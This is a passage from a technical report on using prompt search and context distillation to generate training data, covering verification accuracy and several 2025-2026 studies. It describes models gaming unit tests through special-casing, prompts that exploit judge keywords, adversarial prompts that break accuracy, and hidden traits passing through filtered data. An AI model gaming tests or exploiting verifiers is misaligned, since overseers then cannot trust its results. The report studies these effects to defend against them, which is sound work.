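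Later tests reproduced the gains on retrieval but not on AIME. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) evaluated each optimized prompt five times, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and a single run can be misleading. With Qwen3.5-9B, GEPA raised HotpotQA accuracy from 60.2% to 69.7%, but AIME accuracy went from 63.0% to 60.7%, a difference within the noise. A larger Qwen3.5 model showed no AIME gain either.

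Dumitrescu and colleagues also question whether prompt search needs a pool of candidates. They had a single agent study the failures and revise one prompt over a few rounds. This method roughly matched GEPA on most of the public benchmarks with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts. But on an insurance task, an early revision told the model to answer in plain text instead of through the required submission tool. Every later revision kept the mistake, and GEPA scored ten points higher. A pool makes it easier to recover from such mistakes because the search can continue from another prompt.

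### Fine-tuning on what the better prompt finds

Soylu and colleagues combined prompt search with fine-tuning in a method called BetterTogether. It has three stages, each of them optional:

1. Search for a better prompt, using bootstrapping with random search.
2. Run the model with that prompt on all the training problems, keep the runs with correct final answers, replace the found prompt with the plain one in each example, and fine-tune the model on the result.
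3. Search for a prompt again, now for the fine-tuned model.

The researchers trained each model on examples it had generated itself. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, GSM8K, and Iris, a dataset in which the task is to identify the species of an iris from four measurements. In the table, P stands for prompt search and F for fine-tuning, and the letters appear in the order the steps took place. Each score is the percentage of test problems answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

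| Model and task | Plain | P | F | P→P | F→F | P→F | F→P | P→F→P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B, Iris | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 38.0 | 30.7 | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, HotpotQA | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 32.6 | 13.0 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
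| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Iris | 0.0 | 56.7 | – | 64.0 | – | 26.7 | – | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 44.1 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Iris | 48.0 | 79.3 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 39.3 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

How to interpret these scores depends on the prompt used in testing. Columns ending in P use the prompt from the last search, and the plain, F and F→F columns use the plain prompt. Soylu and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for P→F. It was probably the plain one, because the training examples contained it and the Iris scores of Mistral and Llama-3 fall back close to their plain-prompt level. It is also unclear which prompt the final search in P→F→P starts from. In the conference version of the paper,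 it starts from the plain prompt, but in the preprint, it starts from the prompt found by the earlier search.

If P→F uses the plain prompt, comparing it with F shows what the search adds to the training data. P→F scored higher in all eight cases where both exist. Excluding Iris, the models averaged 33.2% before training, 35.0% after fine-tuning on outputs found with the plain prompt, and 44.0% after fine-tuning on outputs found with the better prompt. With the better prompt and no fine-tuning, they averaged 44.1%. Fine-tuning therefore kept almost all of the prompt's benefit on average on HotpotQA and GSM8K, although Llama-3 lost about four points on HotpotQA. The better prompt also produced more training examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their quality.

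On Iris, the models lost most of the gain from prompt search when they were fine-tuned. Llama-2 scored 0% with the plain prompt and produced too few correct outputs for fine-tuning. Guessing the species at random would be right about a third of the time, so the model probably wasn't giving its answers in the required form. Prompt search raised its accuracy to 56.7%, which made fine-tuning possible, but the fine-tuned model scored only 26.7%. Fine-tuning also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 57.3% to 30.7% and Llama-3's from 79.3% to 44.0%.

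The most likely explanation is that the models received very little training on Iris, which had only 50 training flowers. If 57% of the runs passed, Llama-2 had about 28 examples, and training on them five times in batches of eight makes about 18 updates. On HotpotQA, if the runs passed on a third of the 1,000 training questions, with three model calls each, they would give about 1,000 examples and more than 600 updates. The Iris results are also noisy because the test set has only 50 flowers. Llama-3's three prompt searches scored 62%, 96% and 80%.

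Developers who can keep using a long prompt gain little from the fine-tuning. The full sequence, P→F→P, averaged 51.8% across all nine rows, one percentage point more than prompt search alone. The main reason to fine-tune is to get the same performance from the default prompt.

### Prompt search before reinforcement learning

Ziems and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning stage with a reinforcement learning method, mmGRPO. GRPO compares several outputs for the same input, but a program may call the model many times with different inputs. mmGRPO therefore groups calls by their position in the program, such as the second search query, and gives each call the reward for the whole program run.

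In the combined method, MIPROv2 searched for prompts first, and those prompts stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Averaged over three tasks and two models, the original programs scored 66.3%, prompt search alone 70.0%, reinforcement learning alone 71.2%, and the two together 73.4%. But on a task about answering questions without leaking private information, Qwen3-8B scored higher with reinforcement learning alone (83.3%) than with both (81.1%).

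The clearest case for searching for a better prompt first comes from HoVer, where the program must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning alone raised the score only from 59.5% to 60.2%. After prompt search raised it to 63.4%, reinforcement learning added another 4.9 points. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak starting model produces too few good runs to learn from, the same shortage that limits filtering. Prompt search also used much less compute, averaging 1.4 GPU-hours against about 37 for reinforcement learning.

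The found prompts stayed in place throughout, so these results don't show how well the models would do without them. The method could also draw some of its training runs from a copy of the program with better prompts. That would be closer to the method of this report, but Ziems and colleagues left it for future work. *P^2O* (2026) limits the search to hard problems, where ordinary sampling rarely succeeds. It inserts each problem into the template that works best for it, and alternates between improving the templates and distilling the resulting behaviour into the model.

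### Using failures to write new problems

A prompt search can stall because the same training problems keep exposing the same weaknesses. Forge, which Yuan and Qian (2026) present in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, addresses this by writing new problems. It revises prompts much as GEPA does, but also groups failures by cause. In one run, an agent missed an artist on Spotify because it read only the first page of results, and later missed payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge grouped both failures as "incomplete paginated search".

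When the validation score stops rising, a language model writes four kinds of new problems about the recorded weaknesses. In one example, the model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had his full name, "Michael Andrew Fox". The first new problem asked for another actor's full name. The second asked for an actress's professional name, to prevent the model from always giving full names. The third reused the original clues but asked for the professional name, which made "Michael J. Fox" correct. The fourth added distractor articles about people with similar names.

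A separate verifier agent with search tools then checked whether each new problem was valid and whether it tested the intended weakness. On four benchmarks, it accepted between 73% and 98% of the problems. These rates don't measure how many of the accepted problems had wrong answers.

The choice of problems mattered more than their number. Across eight benchmarks, prompt search on the original problems raised the average from 55.7% to 64.2%. Adding problems generated from random training examples lowered it to 62.4%. Using the recorded failures to guide the generation raised it to 68.2%, and the four kinds of variation brought it to 72.2%.

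The new problems also helped when Yuan and Qian used them to train the model's parameters. With the same number of GRPO steps, adding them raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on HotpotQA, from 69% to 73% on a financial labelling task and from 43% to 51% on a legal one. They didn't compare against adding an equal number of untargeted new problems, so some of the benefit may come from having more data. The optimizer in these experiments was GPT-5.5 and the model being trained was a much smaller Qwen3.5, so Forge doesn't show that a model can write useful problems for itself.

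In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use prompt search to generate mathematics problems. They convert existing word problems into short programs, which GPT-5-mini modifies and turns back into words. A symbolic solver calculates the answer. They search for a modification prompt that produces problems the student model gets wrong, subject to limits on length and quality.

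A search for problems that a model fails can pick easy problems by mistake, because a wrong answer key makes any problem look hard. The solver reduces this risk, but an error in turning the program back into words can still make the answer wrong. In a comparison version, GPT-5-mini rewrote the word problems directly and solved them itself.

Yeo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. It scored 44.6% before training and 51.4% after training on the original problems. Adding symbolic problems generated with a prompt that only asked for a modification raised accuracy to 52.6%, and using optimized prompts instead raised it to 54.7%. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the problems in words, the optimized prompts did slightly worse than the simple one, at 52.6% against 53.3%. The benefit of prompt search depended on whether the problems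 were written in symbols or words, and all these differences are small.

### Overfitting to a few problems

A prompt can fit its training problems too closely. *MAGE* (2026) reports a severe case in which GEPA had only 30 training examples. GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on test problems, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The test set had 50 problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point drop.

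Optimization often makes prompts longer by adding instructions that apply to only a few examples. *TextReg* (2026) points out that such a prompt may do well on test problems of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different ones. Developers who want to use the prompt more widely therefore need to include some of those problems in their tests.

Overfitting is less of a problem when developers use the prompt only to generate training data, because the prompt only has to work on the training problems. Agrawal and colleagues use GEPA to overfit on purpose by giving it the same tasks for training and validation. On 35 tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, GPT-4o at first produced code faster than the standard version on almost none. With GEPA, it did so on more than 20%. Developers could keep every correct output from such a search, whichever prompt produced it.

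The prompt must not contain the answers. An optimizer that sees the training problems can copy them into the prompt, and the outputs for those problems then have the same weakness as outputs found with answer hints. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* found no copied examples in 16 of the 19 prompts it checked. A simple text comparison catches direct copies but not paraphrases.

### Too little variety from one prompt

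A search prompt affects which correct outputs the model produces as well as how many. If the prompt's worked examples all solve equations by substitution, most of the accepted outputs may use substitution too, and the fine-tuned model will mainly learn that method. A higher pass rate makes this harder to notice, because the dataset can be large and accurate but still narrow.

A straightforward remedy is to use several prompts, which GEPA already produces. In the earlier example, the model solves six of eight problems with prompt A and four with prompt B, but using both covers all eight. Keeping only prompt A, which has the better average, would lose two problems. It makes more sense to generate data by sampling with every prompt in the Pareto set.

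Yeo and colleagues found support for using several prompts, at least for writing problems. They optimized four, and the student model's accuracy rose with the number they used. Part of the gain may come from the larger dataset, since each prompt added one new problem per original. Problems also varied much more when they were modified as programs than when they were modified in words, which tended to keep the same characters and objects. The average cosine distance between numerical representations of ten versions of the same problem's text was 0.37 for programs and 0.07 for words.

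*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) trains the model under several prompts at once, and changes the group during training, so that the model doesn't come to depend on any one prompt.

### Prompts that exploit the verifier

Prompt search maximizes the verifier's score, which doesn't always match correctness. If the verifier has a loophole, a prompt with instructions to exploit it will score well. The model then exploits the loophole on every problem, so false positives that were rare under the default prompt can fill the training set.

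*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an example in which a language model scored written explanations. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of them. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better. The judge was also unreliable. It matched human labels exactly on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

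One advantage of prompt search is that developers can read the result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. The optimized prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those descriptions made the model behave better while preserving its legitimate improvements. In their summary, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, they argue that any strategy GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, because GEPA changes only the prompt.

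When the outputs are meant for training, developers should read the prompt before they generate the data. When they later replace it with the default prompt, they remove the plain description of the exploit but leave the exploit in the outputs. The fine-tuned model could then learn the exploit with no text to reveal it.

Reading a prompt won't reveal every problem, because it can change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. The resulting prompt mixed the usual instructions with trivia, such as that honey never spoils. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the words "final answer" instead of the number. Developers should also check a sample of the accepted outputs by hand, or with a second verifier that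 the search did not use.

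## What does the model learn when the helpful prompt is removed before training?

Replacing the search prompt with the default prompt in the training data teaches the model to behave under the default prompt as it did under the search prompt. Researchers call this context distillation.

The model learns more than correct answers this way. The verifier removes outputs, but it doesn't change the proportions among those that remain. If outputs a and b both pass, then

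q(a | x) / q(b | x) = p(a | x, s) / p(b | x, s)

where s is the search prompt, as before. Suppose 10% of the model's correct programs have long comments under the default prompt, and 60% under a search prompt whose examples are full of comments. About 60% of the training programs will then have long comments, and a model that fits the data well will write them at the same rate. Long comments are harmless. But the equation applies to every habit the search prompt encourages, including habits of reasoning that developers would not want.

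### Imitating stored outputs

The simpler form of context distillation trains the model to imitate a fixed set of outputs. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the accepted outputs under the default prompt, as in the first section. Soylu and colleagues did this in BetterTogether, where fine-tuning kept most of the better prompt's benefit on two of three tasks.

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loss to agents. These agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for jobs such as code review, but only 3.2% of about 3.35 million recorded runs loaded a skill successfully and then continued. The researchers picked successful runs in which a broadly useful skill had guided the agent. They deleted the call that loaded the skill, the skill's text and any later reference to it, and kept the agent's other actions. The runs came from real users, and a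 language model judged their quality, so this method is only similar to training on verified outputs.

After training on the edited runs, Qwen3-8B's average quality score on tasks where it had no access to the skill rose by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. But it also loaded skills less often when it still needed them, such as those describing a private interface. On tasks that required a skill, its loading rate fell from 50.0% to 13.2%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. The edited runs had shown an agent starting work without loading a skill, and the models apparently learned to do this in general. Adding one unedited run for every four edited ones restored both rates, but the quality gains shrank, to 1.00 points for the smaller model. Claude Opus 4.8 both selected the training runs and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences.

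### Learning from a prompted copy

A model that imitates stored outputs only practises continuing text written under the search prompt. Under the default prompt it may start an answer differently, and then it is in a position the training data never covered. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, avoid this by letting the model write its own answers during training:

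1. Sample an answer y from the student, the model in training, under the default prompt.
2. Give the same answer to a teacher, usually a frozen copy of the original model, with the helpful prompt in front.
3. At each token of y, compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to every possible next token.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then sample new answers.

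The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the next token v, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ over v, of P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

The order matters. Imitating a teacher's outputs minimises D(teacher ‖ student), the forward KL. Ye and colleagues minimise D(student ‖ teacher), the reverse KL, averaged over the tokens of the student's own answer:

L(θ) = E over x, E over y drawn from p_θ(y | x, d), of (1/|y|) · Σₜ D(p_θ(· | x, d, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_teacher(· | x, s, y₍<t₎))

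Here d is the default prompt, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and y₍<t₎ is the part before token t.

For example, suppose the teacher gives two good next steps a probability of 49.9% each and a mistake 0.2%. One student gives the first good step 98%, the second 1.9% and the mistake 0.1%. Another gives each a third. Forward KL is 1.30 for the first student and 0.39 for the second, so minimising it selects the second student, which covers both good steps but makes the mistake a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.60 for the first and 1.44 for the second, so minimising it selects the first student, which takes the same good step almost every time and so makes fewer errors but shows less variety.

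This procedure has no verifier, so it suits tasks without an automatic check. But it also filters nothing out, so the student moves toward everything the prompted teacher does, including its errors.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. "Offline" means training the model to imitate the teacher's stored outputs. A prompt optimizer produced the prompts for answering medical questions and detecting harmful content. For mathematics and the two puzzle games, the prompt was a list of lessons the model had written about its own earlier attempts. The researchers generated 300 such lists and chose the one that performed best on validation problems.

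| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Offline, no prompt | On-policy, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmful content, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
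| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

On-policy training beat offline training in eight of nine comparisons. It also did less damage to performance on other tasks. After training on the harmful-content prompt, the on-policy model scored about four points higher on medical questions than the offline one. The teacher has to stay fixed, though. Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9% with a fixed teacher but 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student.

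The trained models all beat the prompted original model, which is odd because they were trained to imitate it. Ye and colleagues point out that training exposes the models to additional problems.

Picking the best of several noisy scores may also explain part of the gain. In the mathematics and game experiments, the researchers saved the model every two steps and reported whichever of the 25 versions had the highest test accuracy.

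### When the prompt comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, repeated the on-policy method in 14 combinations of task and model, and averaged the last three checkpoints instead of choosing the best. In seven of the eight combinations that used medical questions or harmful content, the trained model without the prompt now scored slightly below the original model with it. The prompts were also different, so checkpoint selection may not explain the whole change. Excluding Qwen3-8B, which the prompts barely helped, the prompts added about ten points on average, and the trained models still kept about nine of them.

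Giving the trained models the prompt again lowered accuracy in 8 of the 14 combinations, often turning correct answers into wrong ones. Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest case among the medical results. Before training, it scored 60.0% without the prompt and 73.2% with it. After training, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and adding the prompt made 15.7% of its correct answers wrong.

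This can happen because the loss only constrains the student's behaviour under the default prompt. Training changes parameters that also govern its behaviour under the search prompt, so that behaviour can change too.

On the game Frozen Lake, one model lost 41.2% of the games with the prompt that it had won without it, but this figure overstates the harm. The researchers played each game once per condition with random sampling, and a model that wins about 60% of its games would lose many of the games it had won if it replayed them with the same prompt. The medical answers don't have this problem because the model always chose its most likely token.

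Wang and colleagues propose a second term in the loss, which penalises the student when its output with the prompt differs from its output without it:

L = L_on-policy + β · D(p_θ(· | x, d) ‖ p_θ(· | x, s))

This term treats the output without the prompt as fixed, so only the prompted behaviour changes. It reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 points on average. But it can lower performance where the prompt is still useful. One model's win rate on Frozen Lake with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each result comes from a single training run.

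Developers should test the old search prompt on the trained model before using it for another search, because the prompt may now make correct outputs rarer.

### More cheating after training on honest solutions

Training can have a worse side effect than losing some accuracy under an old prompt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions to programming problems, and it cheated more often afterwards.

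Each problem came with visible tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as gaming the tests. The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate solutions with GPT-4o-mini under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It gamed the tests in 28% of its solutions.
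2. Draw ten solutions per problem, use a language model to identify the gamed ones, and keep one honest solution where there was one. This left 146 examples.
3. Remove the system prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the problems and honest solutions.

The trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. In a comparison run, which the post calls standard training, the researchers used the same solutions but left the system prompt in the training data. That model gamed the tests less often than it had before training, so the increase came from removing the prompt.

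The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Training without the system prompt in the data raised the gaming rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. Every model ended up with a higher rate than after standard training, and the effect was strongest for GPT-4o-mini.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed that a test had the wrong answer for the smallest of three numbers, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct function. The filter kept this example because the code was honest.

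A hypothetical example shows how such data can raise one model's gaming rate and lower another's. Suppose a model games the tests in 40% of attempts when its reasoning includes an intention to pass them, and in 5% otherwise. Under the default prompt, its reasoning includes this intention 10% of the time, so it games 8.5% of problems. Under the search prompt, the figure is 60%, and removing the gamed solutions leaves a set in which 49% include the intention. If training carries this 49% over to the default prompt but doesn't change how often the model games with or without the intention, its gaming rate rises to 22%. A model whose reasoning included the intention 90% of the time under the default prompt before training would go from 36.5% down to the same 22%.

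Long enough training should break the link between intending to game and actually gaming, because every example ends in honest code. With 146 examples, the model may have learned the new reasoning faster than the new outcome. Nobody has tested this by training for longer.

### Objections to the experiment

One objection from readers of the post was that the judge may have missed some gamed solutions and the model may have learned from them. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough to check much of it by hand. She had also searched it for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three gamed solutions that the judge had missed. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed. Verifier false positives are therefore an unlikely explanation for the effect.

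The researchers drew ten solutions per problem, so even a problem with a high gaming rate would usually have at least one honest solution. This counts against another reader's suspicion that the filter had discarded the problems on which the model tends to game, leaving those where it talks about gaming without doing it.

The post also claims that training on honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much gaming as standard training on gamed solutions. One reader called this comparison misleading, which seems right, because standard training kept the instruction to game the tests, so the model could learn to game them only when told to. When the instruction was removed in both cases, training on gamed solutions led to more gaming than training on honest ones, so accurate filtering still helped, though it didn't prevent gaming entirely.

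The most important missing experiments are training on the code alone, without the reasoning, and training on reasoning that another model had rewritten. Azarbal agreed that both would be valuable. She also predicted the result of a weaker experiment, choosing honest solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention the tests. If this halved the mentions, she expected the effect to shrink by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for the other models. She expected a smaller reduction for GPT-4o-mini because she suspected that something besides the visible reasoning affected it.

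### Traits that no reader can see in the data

That other influence would be subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and train a student model on the rest without the system prompt. The student often says owl when asked for its favourite animal.

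The procedure is the same as context distillation with a filter, except that the outputs have no apparent connection to the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when student and teacher come from the same model, as they always do when a model trains on its own outputs.

Researchers disagree about how this transfer works. One account is that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, which then appear in the number lists. Another is that the signal lies in the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. A third is that a system prompt shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns this shift. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives some direct support for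 the third account. It measured the shift in 30 students and found that they had moved on average 26% of the way along their teacher's direction. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This increase is hard to explain if the signal depends on the meaning of the text.

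How much of this transfer occurs depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student that updated all its parameters named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained with the smallest version of LoRA, a popular and efficient method that restricts each weight matrix to a simple update, did so 87% of the time. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights also increased the transfer, as did more unique examples. This is a problem because developers might use these same measures to limit side effects.

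A variant called phantom transfer uses data closer to ordinary training data than number lists are. A teacher model with a preference for something like the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. A language model that is told what the preference is then removes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference. Later work found that these answers contain faint traces of the preference that people and language models can often spot, so part of the effect may come from incomplete filtering.

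In the test-gaming experiment, the evidence suggests that visible reasoning was the main cause. Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions also led to more gaming than standard training in all the other models, and transfer between different models is usually weak when the data carries only hidden statistics. Subliminal learning may have contributed to the larger effect on GPT-4o-mini itself, but that difference could also have other causes, such as the model's lower starting rate.

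A related disagreement is about what training reinforces. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, took the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that led to an output. A commenter answered that fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the same tokens more likely, which could be a different computation from the one that produced them. The experiment shows that training reinforces reasoning written in the text, but it doesn't show whether training also reinforces unwritten reasons.

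### Generating under the stricter prompt

If removing a bad prompt before training spreads bad habits, the same might be true of a good prompt and good habits. Azarbal and others developed this idea into recontextualization, a change to reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the developers then train it on those outputs under a more tolerant prompt, so it practises behaving well under instructions that would let it misbehave.

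Removing the helpful prompt before training differs from inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits the misbehaviour during both generation and training, and developers drop the permission afterwards. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the aim of inoculation prompting is to tie the misbehaviour to a context that won't occur in normal use.

| Method | Prompt during generation | Prompt during training |
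|---|---|---|
| Training on outputs found by prompt search | Helpful | Default |
| The test-gaming experiment | Encourages gaming | Neutral |
| Recontextualization | Discourages misbehaviour | More tolerant |
| Inoculation prompting | Permits misbehaviour | The same |

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models with inoculation prompting. They exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt permitted it, and almost never otherwise. Inoculation therefore keeps cheating rare under the default prompt, but the model still cheats whenever someone restores the permission. Recontextualization seems to do better. When Azarbal's group tested models with prompts that encouraged misbehaviour, training under a bad prompt reduced gaming more than training under a neutral one.

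Recontextualization has a drawback because the model trains on outputs it would not have produced under the training prompt. In one experiment that already had a strong monitor for misbehaviour, it lowered the reward on the true objective compared with ordinary training. Azarbal also considers it an open question whether using a bad training prompt is generally a good idea.

### Choosing a search prompt

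A search prompt should make correct outputs more common by explaining the task, showing the answer format or demonstrating a good method, rather than by pressing the model for a high score. A prompt such as "Pass the tests at any cost" may raise the share of accepted outputs, but it also fills the reasoning with thoughts about the tests, which stay in the training data after the prompt is removed. Adding an instruction not to exploit the tests takes almost no effort, and the results on recontextualization suggest that some of its effect will carry over to the trained model.

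Deleting exploits from an automatically optimized prompt, as Biddulph and Carroll did, also lowers the score on the flawed reward, so developers can expect fewer accepted outputs from the cleaned prompt. They can draw more samples to compensate.

The filter should also cover the reasoning, since the model trains on all of it. Reading every trace is impractical for a large dataset, but a simple score could help to choose which ones to read:

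r(y) = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x, d)

The score is high for outputs that are much more likely with the search prompt than without it. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which uses a similar score to pick existing examples that transmit a trait, so the highest-scoring outputs probably carry the most influence from the prompt. Discarding them all would be a mistake, because they also contain most of what the developers want the model to learn.

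An accuracy test won't reveal a change like the one in the test-gaming experiment. Developers can look for it by holding out some problems with deliberately wrong tests and measuring how often the model games those tests under the default prompt before and after training.

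## How accurate must a verifier be?

A weaker model needs a more accurate verifier. If 98% of a model's outputs are wrong, a verifier that mistakenly accepts even a small share of them can accept more wrong outputs than correct ones. The accuracy needed also depends on what kind of mistakes the verifier makes and how developers use its verdicts.

### What each kind of verifier certifies

An external verifier relies on something outside the model being trained, such as an answer key, a test suite or a separate judge. (A model that judges its own answers has further problems.)

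| Verifier | What acceptance shows | How a wrong output can pass | How a correct output can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The final answer equals the key | Bad reasoning reaches the right answer, or the key is wrong | It gives the answer in another form |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The bug affects only untested inputs | A test is wrong |
| Execution check | The program runs without errors | It runs but does the wrong thing | The test machine lacks a file it needs |
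| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The formal statement differs from the intended problem | The formal statement contains a mistake and has no proof |
| Trained judge | Another model rates the output as correct | It has features the judge tends to trust | It uses an unfamiliar method |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies. Answer matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects correct ones. On mathematics its precision was at least 99%, while its recall averaged between 86% and 93%. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%. Many of the rejections of correct answers come from the software's settings. Four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers.

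Unit tests usually err by missing bugs, so they accept incorrect programs. But tests written by a language model can also reject correct ones. In one study in the survey, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair a weak test suite were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Proof checkers are very reliable at checking proofs, but they can't verify that a statement was translated correctly into formal language. One system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%.

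Trained judges vary the most. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) distinguishes discriminative judges, which output a score, from generative ones, which write a critique, and judges that assess only the final answer from those that assess each step. On one mathematics benchmark, a language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges also accept answers with no content. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

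### Precision depends on the pass rate

Let p be the pass rate on a problem. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct output (this is the same as recall), and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Out of N samples, about pN are correct, and the verifier accepts TPR · pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts FPR · (1 − p)N of those. Precision is the correct share of everything accepted, so N cancels:

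precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

If a verifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% checks 1,000 samples at a pass rate of 2%, 20 samples are correct and 980 are wrong. The verifier accepts 19 of the correct ones and 49 of the wrong ones, so precision is about 28%. At a pass rate of 30%, it accepts 285 correct outputs and 35 wrong ones out of the same number of samples, and precision is about 89%. Replacing a weak default prompt with a better search prompt therefore improves both the quality and the quantity of the data without any change to the verifier.

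The table keeps the TPR at 95%.

| Pass rate | Precision if FPR is 5% | Precision if FPR is 1% | FPR needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 98% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 10.6% |

At low pass rates, false positives matter far more than false negatives. With a pass rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 5%, accepting every correct output would raise precision only from 28% to 29%.

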